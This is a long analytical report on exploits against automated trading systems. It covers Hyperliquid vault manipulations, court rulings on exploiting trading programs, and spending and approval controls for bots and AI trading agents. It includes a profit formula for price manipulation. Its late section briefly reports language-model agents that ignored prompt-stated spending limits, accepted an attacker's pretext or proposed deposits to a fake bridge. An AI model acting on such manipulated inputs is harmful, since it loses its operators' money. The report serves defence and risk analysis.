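The attacker could also hold the long position on another exchange. The attacker's gain would then come from traders there, and the vault's loss would go to whoever had bought from the short account.

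The plan's profit depends on the cost of moving the price. Suppose every 2 million tokens bought raises the price by 10 cents. To raise it from $1 to $1.30, the attacker buys 6 million tokens at an average of $1.15. If the attacker later resells them for $1 each, the loss on the tokens is $0.9 million, which leaves a profit of $1.1 million. In a market three times as deep, the attacker would have to buy 18 million tokens. The loss on the tokens would then be $2.7 million, and the plan would lose $0.7 million overall.

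More generally, let d be the number of tokens an attacker would have to buy to double the price, m the margin as a share of the position's starting value, and x the price rise as a fraction. With a starting price of $1, the attacker's profit is:

Profit = qx − qm − dx²/2

The first term is the gain on the long position, the second is the lost margin and the third is the loss on the tokens bought to move the price. Profit is highest when x = q/d, and it is positive there only if:

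q > 2md

In the example, d is 20 million and m is 10%, so the plan can be profitable only if the position exceeds 4 million tokens. Doubling either the required margin or the market's depth would double that threshold. A safe position limit must therefore depend on how easily someone can move the token's price. The formula assumes that each purchase moves the price equally and that the attacker can resell at the original price, so a real exchange would need a safety buffer.

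The limit also has to cover all accounts combined, because an attacker can split a position among many of them. Even then, an exchange can't limit what the attacker holds elsewhere.

### New limits on positions and the vault

Lim's *Hyperliquid to Compensate JELLYJELLY Traders and Strengthen Risk Protocols* describes several changes that Hyperliquid announced after the JELLY attack. Hyperliquid limited the part of HLP that handles liquidations to a small percentage of the vault's total, and set auto-deleveraging to start when that part's own losses passed a threshold. A large loss on one token could therefore trigger auto-deleveraging before it threatened the rest of the vault.

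Hyperliquid also tied its limit on total open positions in each token to the token's market value. OAK Research says the new formula would also account for order-book depth. Depth matters because a token can have a large market value even when few people are willing to trade it. Outside Hyperliquid, JELLY traded less than $500,000 a day, according to Four Pillars, so the attacker's short was worth more than eight days of that trading.

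Four Pillars proposed limiting open positions to ten times recent trading volume and recalculating the limit every 30 seconds. The limit would shrink as trading slowed, but an attacker could try to raise it by trading between their own accounts.

It also criticised the vault for closing positions in equal amounts on a time schedule, regardless of what the market could absorb. Four Pillars suggested trading no more than about 5% of the available depth at a time and offering large positions to outside bidders. These changes would be sensible, but closing a position more slowly leaves the vault exposed for longer.

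Some newer markets on Hyperliquid have no vault to take over losing positions. *Liquidation Mechanics*, from trade.xyz, warns users of its markets to expect auto-deleveraging instead. This leaves attackers no vault to exploit, but profitable traders can have their positions closed without warning.

### POPCAT and Fartcoin

On 12 November 2025, an attacker combined a liquidation with false orders. According to ForkLog, which cites the pseudonymous analyst MLMabc, the attacker withdrew $3 million from OKX, split it among 19 wallets and built a long position in the token POPCAT. They also placed about $20 million of buy orders at $0.21. *Explained* (2025), an analysis by the security firm Halborn, says the orders attracted other buyers and raised the price.

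The long position grew to about $30 million. The attacker then cancelled the buy orders, the price fell and the exchange liquidated the position within seconds. The attacker lost the $3 million. The vault took over more than $25 million of the position and lost $4.9 million, as The Defiant's *Large POPCAT Trades Result in $5 Million Loss for Hyperliquid Vault* reports.

Traders on the other side gained what the attacker and the vault lost. The attacker may have held short positions on other accounts and profited overall despite losing $3 million. The attacker may instead have wanted to damage Hyperliquid, as MLMabc suspected.

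The loss also shows that the new position limits still let someone build a position too large for the vault to close safely. In *Auto reverse-engineering the Hyperliquid risk engine, with some agentic help*, Marziano later found a possible gap in auto-deleveraging. On Hyperliquid's test network, the software did not auto-deleverage most insolvent accounts until their combined losses reached $5 million, but it flagged certain tokens, including JELLY, for immediate auto-deleveraging. The POPCAT loss was just below $5 million, but this may be a coincidence, since the live exchange may use different settings.

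Another suspected attack, on 8 April 2026, used the token Fartcoin. CryptoPotato's *Fartcoin Manipulation Attempt Backfires with $3M Liquidation* reports $15 million of long positions across four wallets, while *FARTCOIN's 32% Surge, 30% Crash Exposes Hyperliquid Vulnerability* (2026) reports about $25 million across three wallets, opened within seven minutes near the day's highest price.

The exchange liquidated the positions soon afterwards. The vault took over about $13 million of them and lost roughly $1.5 million. This time auto-deleveraging activated, closing the positions of traders who had bet on a fall. The security firm PeckShield estimated that the trader lost $3 million on Hyperliquid but probably made more from positions elsewhere, though nobody has proved that those positions existed.

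The ether, POPCAT and Fartcoin losses total about $10.4 million, a small share of the vault's lifetime profit, but they may have driven depositors away. HLP's deposits fell from $603.9 million in September 2025 to $268.6 million in June 2026. Loke thinks the repeated attacks were one likely reason. Another was that the vault often went weeks or months with little profit.

### The argument over intervention

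In the JELLY case, the validators closed the market, which stopped the vault's loss from growing. They also chose the settlement price, $0.0095. Hyperliquid later gave the closing price as $0.037555, and the difference was worth about $11 million to the vault.

OAK Research defended the intervention because it protected depositors from a price that an attacker had manipulated. OAK Research added that Hyperliquid had never hidden its partial centralisation, and that a small group of validators could act quickly. The Hyperliquid Foundation refunded traders with long positions as if those positions had settled at $0.037555, except for accounts it had flagged.

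Arkham acknowledged that the decision limited the loss, but pointed out that it overrode the exchange's automated rules. Blockworks' *A perp too far* called this power to override the rules a "validator put", after the put option, which protects its owner against a fall in price. Validators had rescued the exchange's own vault at the expense of traders on the winning side. Rekt claimed that nodes run by the foundation behind the exchange held 81% of the tokens that determine validators' voting power. If so, the foundation had a large say in a decision that benefited the exchange's vault.

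Gracy Chen, chief executive of the exchange Bitget, warned that Hyperliquid might become "FTX 2.0", after the exchange that collapsed in 2022. Chen runs a competitor, but the conflict of interest at Hyperliquid was real. The refunds compensated most of the traders who would otherwise have lost out, but those traders had no guarantee of this when the validators voted.

Closing the market is easier to justify than choosing a price after the fact. Hyperliquid later let validators vote on the blockchain to delist risky tokens, which makes part of this power explicit, but neither Lim nor OAK Research describes a rule for setting the price in such a vote. Staff stepped in again after the POPCAT attack, closing the vault's position by hand and temporarily halting withdrawals.

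## What courts have decided about exploiting trading systems

Hyperliquid's validators could close a market and choose a price without deciding whether the attacker had broken the law, but courts have had to decide this in several criminal cases. In the four cases below, people took money from automated systems, and only one conviction has lasted.

| Case | What the traders did | Main charges | Outcome |
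|---|---|---|---|
| Timber Hill (Norway) | Moved a robot's quotes with small, real trades | Market manipulation | Acquittal by three votes to two, 2012 |
| Coscia (US) | Placed large orders he meant to cancel | Spoofing and commodities fraud | Conviction, upheld on appeal in 2017 |
| Eisenberg (US) | Pushed up a token's price and borrowed against it | Commodities fraud and manipulation, wire fraud | Conviction by a jury, set aside by the judge in 2025 |
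| Peraire-Bueno (US) | Separated the trades in sandwich bots' bundles | Wire fraud and money-laundering conspiracy | Mistrial in 2025, acquittal by the judge in 2026 |

### Why the Oslo traders went free

The Oslo District Court convicted both day traders in October 2010. It gave them suspended prison sentences of 120 and 90 days and confiscated 165,000 and 105,000 kroner. An appeal court acquitted them a year later, and prosecutors took the case to Norway's Supreme Court. Nobody disputed the facts by then, so the five judges only had to interpret the law.

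Norway's Securities Trading Act banned trades that were likely to give misleading signals about the supply, demand or price of a share, and trades that secured an abnormal or artificial price. Judge Webster, who wrote the lead opinion, found that the traders had made both kinds.

They had made their small purchases to move the robot's price, not to acquire more shares. Two court-appointed experts thought an alert trader would have recognized this, because a genuine buyer would first have bought all the shares on offer at the lower price. Webster answered that recognizing it took a trained eye, since other traders could not tell that one person was making all the purchases. It also did not matter that the trades were real and sometimes lost money.

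She also considered the price artificial because it came from the robot's automatic response instead of ordinary supply and demand. In 2011 the EU's Court of Justice had ruled that even a very brief price could count as manipulation. In that case, a trader pushed a share's price down to €73 for one second and bought 4,350 shares. The price soon settled at €80.15, giving the trader a gain of almost 10%.

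But Norwegian criminal law lets judges acquit when the words of a statute cover more than lawmakers meant to punish. Webster thought this ban was worded that broadly, because ordinary trading often gives misleading signals. For example, an investor who splits a large purchase into small orders hides the real demand for a share, and nobody prosecutes that. She therefore asked how the market regarded the traders' conduct, and whether that conduct had harmed the market or could have harmed it.

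Several facts counted against the traders. They clearly intended to manipulate the price, they had no worthwhile purpose, and Norwegian regulations listed a quickly reversed price change as a possible sign of manipulation. In their favour, the experts and other market participants said traders generally accepted this kind of conduct. The two men had also traded openly and given no false information. They were small traders who moved prices only briefly, and their trades led Timber Hill to drop an irrational rule.

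Webster also thought a firm might reasonably use an imperfect program and accept occasional losses to alert counterparties if a better program would cost more. She was reluctant to use criminal law to stop investors from adapting to a programmed pattern. On these grounds she voted to acquit, though with doubt ("under tvil").

Her reasoning is weakest on how other traders would have understood the purchases. She said the activity could have misled them into thinking there was special interest in the shares when she considered whether the ban applied. But in deciding whether to punish it, she accepted the experts' view that the small purchases had not misled them about the price. There is also no sign that Timber Hill had knowingly accepted the robot's flaw.

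Judge Tønder agreed that the ban covered the trades, but he would have convicted the traders. In his view, an exception for legitimate conduct could not protect people who created a false price only to profit from it. If the traders had wanted to expose a flaw, they could have told the regulator, who could also have said whether they were allowed to continue. He gave brokers' opinions little weight because the regulator had not approved the practice. The small sums did not matter to him, because the two men had traded this way repeatedly, as a business.

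Tønder also argued that Norway had adopted common European rules and should not apply them more leniently than other countries. Judge Tjomsland agreed with him, while Judges Endresen and Falkanger sided with Webster.

The narrow result gave other traders little guidance. *Norwegian Day Traders Cleared of Wrongdoing*, a Financial Times article reposted by AmCham Norway, reports that one defendant's lawyer welcomed the verdict but regretted that the court had not clarified the rules on manipulation.

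### How European rules have changed

The rules in the Timber Hill case came from a 2003 EU directive. The EU's Market Abuse Regulation replaced that directive in 2016 and took effect in Norway in 2021. It still bans misleading signals and artificial prices, and now also bans attempted manipulation. Its examples of manipulation include some algorithmic trading strategies.

A supplementary EU regulation describes momentum ignition, in which a trader uses orders or real trades to start a price trend, encourages others to extend it, and then closes a position at a better price. The Oslo traders did something close to this, although they needed only one robot to respond.

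A Norwegian court would probably find it harder to acquit them today. Tønder's argument for consistency is stronger now that the same regulation applies across Europe. But Norway still sets its own criminal penalties, so the exception Webster used may survive in criminal cases even if a regulator could impose a fine.

### Why Coscia's orders were deceptive

Michael Coscia's large orders were also real in one sense, because other traders could have accepted them before his software cancelled them. He argued this on appeal, but the Seventh Circuit upheld his conviction and three-year prison sentence.

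The court focused on what Coscia intended when he placed each order. The US Congress had banned spoofing in 2010, defining it as placing an order with the intent to cancel it before it trades. Traders may lawfully use orders that cancel automatically, such as one that must trade immediately or not at all, because they want those orders to trade if the conditions are right. Coscia didn't want his large orders to trade under almost any conditions. His programmer's testimony and the speed of the cancellations helped prove this.

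Unlike Coscia, the Oslo traders wanted every one of their orders to trade. That difference is important, but it doesn't fully explain why they went free, since Webster found that their trades gave misleading signals too. The American law also defined the forbidden conduct precisely, and what Coscia did fitted the definition. The Norwegian law was so broad that judges had to decide where punishment should stop.

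### Eisenberg and the missing false statement

In October 2022 Avraham Eisenberg pushed up the price of a token on Mango Markets, an exchange run by smart contracts. He then borrowed more than $100 million in cryptocurrency against his inflated position. A New York jury convicted him in 2024 of commodities fraud, commodities manipulation and wire fraud, but Judge Arun Subramanian set aside all three convictions in May 2025.

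The judge threw out the two commodities convictions because prosecutors had brought the case in the wrong district. Eisenberg had traded from Puerto Rico, and prosecutors had not shown enough of a connection to New York. The decision did not establish that his trades were lawful.

The wire fraud ruling matters more for other blockchain cases. Wire fraud is the federal crime of using electronic communications to obtain money or property by deception. According to the law firm Steptoe's *SDNY Crypto-Fraud Acquittal Highlights Limits Of Wire Fraud Statute* (2026), Subramanian acquitted Eisenberg of it because prosecutors had not proved that he made a materially false representation. A statement is material if it could influence the recipient's decision.

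US prosecutors can appeal an acquittal of this kind, because a successful appeal would simply restore the jury's verdict. But the judge in the Peraire-Bueno case still relied on the ruling in November 2026, and Steptoe, writing ten days later, mentions no decision overturning the acquittal.

### The Peraire-Bueno trial

Since the Peraire-Bueno brothers did not dispute how they had taken the money, their trial was about whether they had lied to anyone.

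Prosecutors said the brothers falsely presented themselves as an honest validator. IBTimes UK's *MIT-Educated Brothers Walk Free as Judge Declares $25 Million Ethereum Heist Mistrial* reports that prosecutors also relied on the zeros in the block header, which they said "poisoned" the block. To convict, jurors had to agree that the brothers intentionally made at least one false representation to get the money.

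The defence called it "nonsensical" to accuse someone of posing as an honest validator, according to Blockworks' *Crypto trials need clearer explanations of DeFi and its rules*. It argued that everything had happened in code anyone could read, and compared the brothers to a football team that deliberately breaks a rule and accepts the penalty. Prosecutors instead compared them to someone who takes a device into a casino to beat the system.

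The football comparison had some basis in how Ethereum works. The network expelled the brothers' validator and took about 1 ether as a penalty for signing two blocks in the same turn, BTC-ECHO's *Ethereum* reports. At about $2,000 an ether, the penalty was less than 0.01% of what the brothers had gained.

The two sides also disagreed about intent. Prosecutors asked for an instruction that the brothers could be guilty without knowing their actions were illegal, and the defence objected. DL News' *Jury left sleepless, crying and confused as mistrial declared* reports that Judge Jessica Clarke partly agreed with the prosecution. She told jurors that acting wrongfully meant acting with a bad purpose, and that the brothers did not have to know they were breaking the law.

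The jury deliberated for three days and sent the judge 11 notes. Clarke declared a mistrial on 7 November 2025 after the jurors said they could not agree. One juror later said the hard part was understanding the law and finding the right standard to apply.

Prosecutors quickly asked for another trial, to start as early as February 2026, according to Bloomberg's *MIT Crypto Brothers Should Face New Trial Next Year, US Says* (2025). But the defence had asked Clarke to rule the evidence too weak to support a conviction. She agreed and acquitted both brothers on 16 November 2026.

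### Why the judge acquitted the brothers

Clarke first considered the bait trades, which prosecutors had treated as part of the deception. She found that the brothers had not promised the bots anything by submitting them. According to BTC-ECHO, she reasoned that a trader who puts a purchase in the public mempool does not agree to be the victim of a sandwich trade. The bait trades also went through less than a minute later, according to Steptoe, so they were not fake.

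She then considered the invalid header. The relay never checked the two fields that the brothers had set to zero, so the false values could not have affected its decision to release the bots' transactions. The signature was a harder question because the relay did check it. Prosecutors saw it as a promise to publish a valid block, but Clarke found they had not ruled out that it meant the validator would either propose the block or pay the penalty.

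The judge accepted that the brothers may have defeated the purpose of the relay's software, but said that alone was not fraud. Protos' *Code is Law* quotes her description of Ethereum as a "trustless, highly adversarial environment with no terms of use". The evidence at trial showed how the software worked, but not that the brothers had agreed to any rules for using it.

In Clarke's view, this distinguished the case from spoofing. Regulated markets prohibit spoofing, so other traders can take an order as a sign of genuine interest.

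The acquittal appears to be final. The decision closes the case, according to UA.News' *US court acquits brothers in alleged $25 million Ethereum fraud case*, which relays a CoinDesk report. The US Supreme Court held in *United States v. Martin Linen Supply Co.* (1977) that prosecutors cannot appeal when a judge acquits for lack of evidence after a jury has failed to agree, because a successful appeal would lead to a second trial.

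### Whether someone can deceive a program

People build trading software to act on information for them, so someone can defraud the operator by sending the software false information. The defence's claim that code cannot be honest or dishonest therefore goes too far. Many of the traders who lost money to Coscia were using software, and the courts still treated his orders as deceptive. The Norwegian ban applied to trades that were likely to mislead, even if no one was deceived.

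According to published accounts, Clarke asked what the brothers had represented and whether it could have changed what the relay did, and her decision does not depend on the idea that software cannot be deceived. Under her approach, false data can be material if a program checks it, but not if the program ignores it.

The fewer checks an operator's software makes, the harder it may be to prove that an attacker deceived it. Similarly, a guard who lets everyone through without looking at their passes has not been deceived by a forged one, even if the person carrying it is dishonest.

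The fake wrappers that tricked jaredfromsubway might give prosecutors a better argument. The bot relied on the wrappers' false results, so they affected its behaviour, unlike the zeros in the block header. But a court would still have to accept that a function's name or response can be a representation by its author. Clarke held that traders' expectations about how a system works do not by themselves create promises.

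### Whether code defines consent

The cryptocurrency think tank Coin Center, which supported the brothers, made a broader argument, quoted by DL News. It said that open blockchains define honesty in mathematics and punishment in code, and that courts make the system less stable if they add their own ideas of fairness afterwards.

There is a good argument for treating transactions that the network accepts as lawful where the code sets a known penalty. Validators need to know in advance what they may do, and vague ideas about the software's purpose are a poor basis for a prison sentence. But if every accepted transaction were lawful, taking money from a faulty contract would never be theft. The attacker who emptied 0xbad sent valid instructions, but its operator had not meant to give the money away.

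Clarke ruled only on whether the evidence proved the charges before her, and did not endorse that broader view. She said she was not deciding whether the brothers had acted morally or committed other crimes. Blockworks points out that prosecutors accused the brothers of stealing the money but never charged them with theft.

Webster's point about imperfect programming is a milder version of the consent argument. An operator who knowingly accepts a flaw has less reason to complain when someone exploits it. But one operator's consent doesn't determine whether a trader manipulated a public market, because other people also rely on the market's prices. Tønder saw false prices as the central problem in the Timber Hill case and thought it didn't matter that bad programming had made them possible.

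### Whether the victims' own conduct matters

The bot operators in the Peraire-Bueno case lost money on a strategy that relied on making other people's trades more expensive. Some jurors may have felt that they therefore deserved less protection. Clarke used the bots' strategy more narrowly, to work out what a bait trade could reasonably have implied to the operators.

The outcomes of the other cases didn't depend on how sympathetic the victims were. Timber Hill provided a useful service by quoting prices for shares that few people traded, yet the men who exploited it went free. If fraud law protected only harmless trading strategies, courts would have to judge the victim's business before deciding whether the defendant had lied.

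### What an operator can expect from the law

Operators have the best chance of legal protection when the attacker placed false orders on a regulated exchange. Exchange rules and spoofing laws give prosecutors a clear standard, and the pattern of cancellations can help prove intent. An operator whose quoting rule loses money to real trades has a less certain case, and the outcome may depend on the country and on how much the trades affected other people.

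Prosecutors who charge wire fraud on a blockchain need to identify a specific false statement that could have affected the system. Breaking an unwritten custom or using the software in an unintended way isn't enough. Steptoe suggests that binding terms of use might have brought the brothers' conduct closer to spoofing. A relay could require validators to agree that their signature is a promise to publish the block unchanged. A bot's operator has no similar way to bind a stranger who creates a token and waits for the bot to buy it.

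Victims can also sue, even after an acquittal, and civil courts require less proof than criminal courts. They would face the same difficulty if they claimed fraud but could not point to a false statement, though they could try a claim that does not require one. They would also have to identify the attacker and find the money.

Any legal remedy is likely to be slow. The Oslo case ended more than four years after the last trade, and the Peraire-Bueno case took more than three and a half years. Asking for the money back is quicker but may not work. Svend Egil Larsen, one of the Oslo traders, told the Financial Times that UBS later forgot to set a minimum price on one of its algorithms and sold him shares cheaply. The bank phoned to ask him to reverse the trade, and he refused.

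## Limits on what a system may authorise and lose

Victims rarely get their money back quickly, if at all, so operators benefit from limiting in advance how much a trading system can lose. Such limits can work even after an attacker has manipulated the system's decisions, because they don't depend on detecting the attack. They restrict how much the system can spend, which contracts it can deal with and what permissions it can leave open.

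### Treating open allowances as losses

The bot jaredfromsubway counted its profit on each trade but ignored any allowance that stayed open afterwards. A stricter check would treat an open allowance as money already lost:

Score = (B₁ − B₀) − (A₁ − A₀)

B₀ and B₁ are the bot's balance before and after the trade, and A₀ and A₁ are the total allowances held at those times by untrusted contracts, meaning any the operator has not vetted. The bot's contract calculates the score as the last step of the trade and reverses the whole trade if the score is not positive. The formula is an illustration, and a working bot would need further rules.

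Blockaid describes one early trade in which the bot approved about 0.602 WETH and gained about 0.00112 WETH. The table compares the score when the fake wrapper uses up its allowance with the score when it doesn't.

| | Allowance used up | Allowance left open |
|---|---|---|
| Change in balance | +0.00112 | +0.00112 |
| Change in allowances | 0 | +0.602 |
| Score | +0.00112 | −0.60088 |
| Decision | Accept | Reject |

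Rejecting the trade also cancels the approval, because Ethereum undoes every step of a failed transaction. The bot would lose only the network fee. The check has to run inside the trade, because a separate transaction to cancel the approval might arrive after the attacker had used it.

A rejection is also useful information. BlockSec considers an unused allowance after an apparently successful trade a strong sign of a malicious token. According to Blockaid, the 66 contracts in the final sweep had identical code, so after one rejection the bot could have refused the rest, although a more careful attacker would vary the code.

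Extra checks cost gas, and sandwich bots have thin profit margins. *Open vs. Sealed* (2026), a study of 2.2 million MEV trades, found that the median sandwich trade extracted $3.01 and that sandwich bots paid about 95% of what they extracted to get their trades into blocks. If that share applied to the median trade, its operator kept about 15 cents. At a gas price of 10 billionths of an ether and $2,000 an ether, that buys 7,500 units of gas. Reading one allowance should cost much less, but a long series of checks could use up the profit.

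Luo and colleagues found that bots with a rule that reversed trades earning too little had average profit margins 24% lower than bots without one. The rule may not have caused the difference, because cautious operators may also choose safer, less profitable trades.

### What the score misses

A theft that uses an old allowance can still get a positive score. Suppose an untrusted contract holds an allowance of 92 WETH from an earlier trade. During a new trade, it takes 50 WETH from the bot and pays back 0.001 WETH. The bot's balance falls by 49.999 WETH, but the allowance falls by 50, so the score is +0.001 and the bot accepts the trade. To prevent this, the bot's contract should also require its balance to rise, and the operator should cancel all old allowances before relying on the score.

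An unlimited approval would make the score so negative that it would be meaningless. The contract could instead count the total allowances or the bot's balance, whichever is smaller, since an attacker can't take more than the bot holds at the time. The attacker could still take money that the operator deposited later.

A check at the end of a trade also can't stop a stranger who can order a transfer without starting a trade. Most of the bots that Yang and colleagues could exploit apparently had this flaw, so their operators would need to apply the check to every function that could move or approve tokens. Where the attacker needed the operator to start a trade, the check would probably have detected the missing tokens and reversed the theft.

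A score that counts only WETH would reject every sandwich trade, because after the first purchase the bot has spent WETH and holds a token it has not yet sold. The contract has to include the value of that token, which requires a reliable price.

### Capping the total that others can take

An operator can add a second limit in case the bot fails to cancel an allowance. This limit should apply to the total that untrusted contracts can take, because an attacker can easily get around a cap on each approval.

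If jaredfromsubway had limited each approval to 10 WETH, the attacker would have needed 148 open allowances to take the same amount of WETH, instead of the 16 that The Block reported. CertiK counted 131 fake wrappers that the attacker had already created, so getting 148 allowances would not have been hard.

A cap of 100 WETH on the total of all open allowances would have worked much better. With one allowance of 92.16 WETH open, the bot could not have granted another of that size. The attacker could have taken at most about $174,000, or 2% of the actual loss, if the cap also counted the dollar value of USDC and USDT allowances.

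An ordinary token allowance can't enforce this kind of cap, because it limits only how much of one token one contract can take. A second survey titled *SoK*, on payments between AI agents on blockchains, describes wallets with programmable rules that can limit an agent's cumulative spending and how often it spends.

The program enforcing a cap should reserve the money before it signs a transaction. *AESP* (2026), a proposed payment system for AI agents, counts these reservations towards daily, weekly and monthly budgets. It releases a reservation if signing fails, but keeps it once a signed transaction has left the system, because the agent could still send the transaction to the network. The same rule would make sense for a sandwich bot, because its signed purchase remains valid even if someone removes the rest of the bundle.

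For an approval, the program could keep the money reserved until the blockchain showed that the allowance was back to zero. That might take a block or two, so a bot with several large trades in progress would miss some opportunities.

### Lists of permitted tokens and contracts

A bot that trades only tokens on an approved list can't buy one that an attacker has just created. A list of trading pools gives less protection, because anyone can set up a genuine pool for a malicious token. Nearly all the attacks that Yang and colleagues confirmed relied on a malicious token.

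Checking pools would have helped jaredfromsubway, though. According to BlockSec, the attacker made the fake pools with their own pool-creating contract. *MEV Is a Trap and the Smartest Bots Are the Prey* gives code that recognises a genuine pool by recalculating its address from the address of the exchange's official pool-creating contract. A similar check would have rejected the fake pools, but the attacker could then have put the fake tokens in genuine pools.

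The protection a list of permitted contracts offers also depends on who can change it. Gingu and Xie, writing for the security firm OpenZeppelin, describe a bot that lost 20 ether after running code from another contract. Someone with special privileges had added that contract to the bot's permitted list only hours earlier. A waiting period for new entries, or a second person's approval, would give the operator a chance to notice such an addition.

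### How much business a list gives up

The main objection to a list of approved tokens is that many bots make their money from unfamiliar ones, so the list would stop those bots from working. Luo and colleagues' data support part of this. Between January 2023 and December 2024, sandwich bots traded 28,071 different tokens and arbitrage bots traded 5,264. Liquidation bots traded only 102, few enough for a person to review each one.

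About half of the bots' transactions (50.3%) involved at least one of five major tokens: WETH, USDT, USDC, DAI and WBTC (which tracks bitcoin). The other transactions earned 37.3% less on average, which implies that they produced about 38% of profits.

The 38% is a minimum, and a sandwich bot held to a strict list could lose far more. A trade between WETH and an unknown token counts as involving a major token, but a bot limited to the five major tokens could not make it.

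Avoiding only very new tokens might cost much less. Luo and colleagues classified the transactions that gave bots an opportunity and found that trades in new, obscure tokens made up only 4.4% of those leading to sandwich trades and 6.7% of those leading to arbitrage, though some large trades in new tokens may have been counted as large trades instead. But bots that could spot opportunities in new tokens earned 28.6% more on average, which may partly reflect better design in other ways.

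An attacker could get around a waiting period by creating the tokens in advance. Raising a token's limit after each successful trade would be worse. The jaredfromsubway attacker let the bot profit for most of a day, so a limit based on past trades would have risen just before the theft.

A better compromise is to restrict approvals but not other trades. Jaredfromsubway needed no approval for most of its trades. If it had granted approvals only to listed contracts, it could have continued most of its business with unfamiliar tokens and lost nothing to the fake wrappers. BlockSec gives no figure for the profit from trades that need approvals, so the cost of this restriction is uncertain, but it is probably well below that of a full token list.

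Such limits could save operators large sums compared with the profits from sandwiching. *Open vs. Sealed* reports that sandwich bots extracted $66.5 million but kept about $3.3 million after paying to get into blocks. Jaredfromsubway lost more than twice that profit in one transaction.

### Keeping little money in the trading wallet

An attacker can't take money that the trading contract doesn't hold. If 0xbad had moved its 804 WETH gain to a separate wallet in the same transaction, the attacker could have taken only about 297 WETH instead of 1,101, according to gmhacker.eth's figures.

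Some bots can operate with a small balance by using flash loans to borrow what they need for each trade. Luo and colleagues found that 722 of 1,283 arbitrage bots used flash loans, compared with 95 of 605 sandwich bots. A sandwich bot would have to repay a flash loan for its purchase before it could sell, so it needs its own capital, and a smaller balance means smaller trades. A bot that uses flash loans also has to accept callbacks like the one that exposed 0xbad.

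Estimates of how much profit a system would lose by making only smaller trades differ widely. *Open vs. Sealed* found that the top 1% of MEV trades accounted for 68% of the value extracted, so a limit that blocked the largest opportunities could be expensive. Luo and colleagues found that trades earning more than $1,000 brought in only 2.21% of profits. The two studies used different samples and may have measured profit differently.

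But a profitable trade doesn't always need much capital. A limit of ten times expected profit would have held the STG purchase of April 2023 to 3.5 WETH and cut the bot's loss from $5 million to about $7,000, with almost no effect on its expected profit. The right limit depends on the strategy, since arbitrage between two dollar tokens may need a large trade to earn a small, fairly safe profit.

### Prices the attacker does not set

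The STG purchase also shows why a bot should not value tokens at the price in the pool where it bought them. The purchase left almost no STG in the pool, which drove up its price there. Under the usual constant-product formula, the bot's $3 of STG would at that price have been worth more than a billion ether, roughly ten times all the ether in existence.

Checking the price against another source would have blocked the purchase. A bot can get a second price from an oracle, a service that publishes outside data on the blockchain. Luo and colleagues found that, of the 506 bots with trading logic in their contracts, 171 used an oracle that reported prices from several exchanges, 219 read the price from an exchange's own contracts, and some did both. The exchange's price is useful for calculating a trade, but an attacker who controls the pool can set it.

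Independent prices are hard to find for the assets that attackers prefer. Fake tokens such as fWETH have no outside price, so a bot that required one could not trade them at all. In the JELLY attack, someone bought the token on other markets, so outside prices rose too. Timber Hill's robot traded shares that had few other buyers and sellers, so its own quotes often set the price. Its operator could have limited how far the quotes moved within a few minutes, which would have reduced the Oslo traders' profit but also made the robot react too slowly to real news.

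### A separate program that authorises transfers

An operator can give the signing key to a separate program that rejects any transaction outside fixed rules, even if the trading program requests it. The security firm Trail of Bits recommends keeping signing systems apart from everyday business systems and verifying each transaction on an independent system. It also recommends listing everything a wallet can authorise, including transfers, delegation and arbitrary data. A signer that checked only transfers would have missed the approvals that jaredfromsubway granted.

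*SoK*, the survey of AI agents in commerce, discusses other ways to limit what an agent can do with its credentials. These include requiring several signatures, issuing access keys that work only for certain tasks, and keeping the signing key in a hardware security module, a device built to protect it. *SoK* warns that the resulting delay may be too long for high-frequency trading.

A hardware module or second signer doesn't help if it approves whatever the bot proposes. Nobody stole jaredfromsubway's key, so a hardware module that accepted every request would have signed the same approvals, and so would a second signer that repeated the bot's simulation. The signer should apply rules that hold even if the simulation is wrong, such as a cap on open allowances.

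Signing rules can also conflict. In *AESP*, the signer checks a payment's size, the time, the recipient and the remaining budget, among other things. If the operator sets several policies, the signer approves a payment that meets any one of them. Suppose an everyday policy allows payments of up to $100 and an emergency policy allows up to $5,000. If the emergency policy has no other restrictions, the agent can send $5,000 on an ordinary day. Requiring a payment to meet every policy would be safer, but would make the emergency policy useless.

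### Limits for language-model agents

An operator can tell a language model never to spend more than $500 a day, but the model may ignore the instruction or accept an attacker's reason for breaking it, as the Freysa agent did. *Agent Contracts* (2026) calls limits stated in a prompt "soft enforcement", because they work only if the model follows them. Under hard enforcement, the surrounding software checks the limits between the model's actions and stops the model when it reaches one. This works for any model, even one an attacker has completely misled.

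A spending check that runs only after the money is spent can come too late. *Token Budgets* (2026) catalogues 63 cases in which AI agents overran their computing budgets, and notes that tools which check spending only after a call let one excessive call through per session. That may be acceptable when a call costs a few cents, but a trading agent could lose everything in one order. *Token Budgets* recommends reserving a cautious estimate of the cost before each call, because the exact cost isn't known until afterwards. Trading software could similarly reserve enough before each order to cover the worst price the agent would accept.

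The paper also recommends two layers of limits, one in the agent's own software and one set by the service provider. For a trading agent, the broker could enforce the second limit, which would still apply if someone altered the agent's software.

*APEX* (2026) tested a spending policy for agents that pay for access to online services. The policy reduced spending by 27.3%, or $150, compared with the same payment system without it. Only 52.8% of requests succeeded because, according to the paper, the policy blocked those that would have exceeded the budget. The result suggests that software can reliably enforce a budget, but a low budget also blocks useful work.

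*APEX* counts only completed payments towards the daily total. This stops unpaid requests from using up the budget, but two requests checked at the same moment might both pass before either payment counted. Reserving the money first, as *AESP* proposes, would prevent that.

The small test in *Proof-Gated Signing* gives more direct evidence about attacks. Claude Opus 5.5 and Claude Haiku both proposed depositing money in a fake bridge, and a separate check on the transaction blocked the deposits. Published tests of the payment standards themselves seem scarce. ATXP, a payment system for agents, refuses further service when an agent's wallet is empty, according to *Token Budgets*. That limits the loss to the wallet's balance but does not protect the balance itself.

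An outside limit also needs its own source of information. The TradeTrap agent kept selling because its records were false. Capping its bets at 100% of capital would have greatly reduced its losses, but only if the program enforcing the cap read the agent's positions from the broker. If the program had used the altered records, it would not have detected a breach.

Spending limits also allow bad trades that are small enough to fall within them. An agent that sells its shares because of a false news story may stay within every limit, because the sale looks like any other.

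### How the controls would have changed each loss

The estimates below assume the attacker acted as in the original case. An attacker who knew about a control might have chosen a different method or target.

| Control | Case | Likely effect | Cost in speed or missed trades |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reject trades that leave an allowance open | Jaredfromsubway, 2026 | Prevented the loss | A little gas on each trade |
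| Approve only listed contracts | Jaredfromsubway, 2026 | Prevented the loss | Some trades that need approvals |
| Cap all open allowances at 100 WETH | Jaredfromsubway, 2026 | Limited it to about $174,000 | Some large trades when others are unfinished |
| Trade only five major tokens | Salmonella, 2021 | Prevented the loss | At least 38% of profits for an average bot, and probably more for a sandwich bot |
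| Check balances and allowances after each trade | 104 attacks on bots' callbacks, 2021–25 | Probably prevented most losses | A little gas on each trade |
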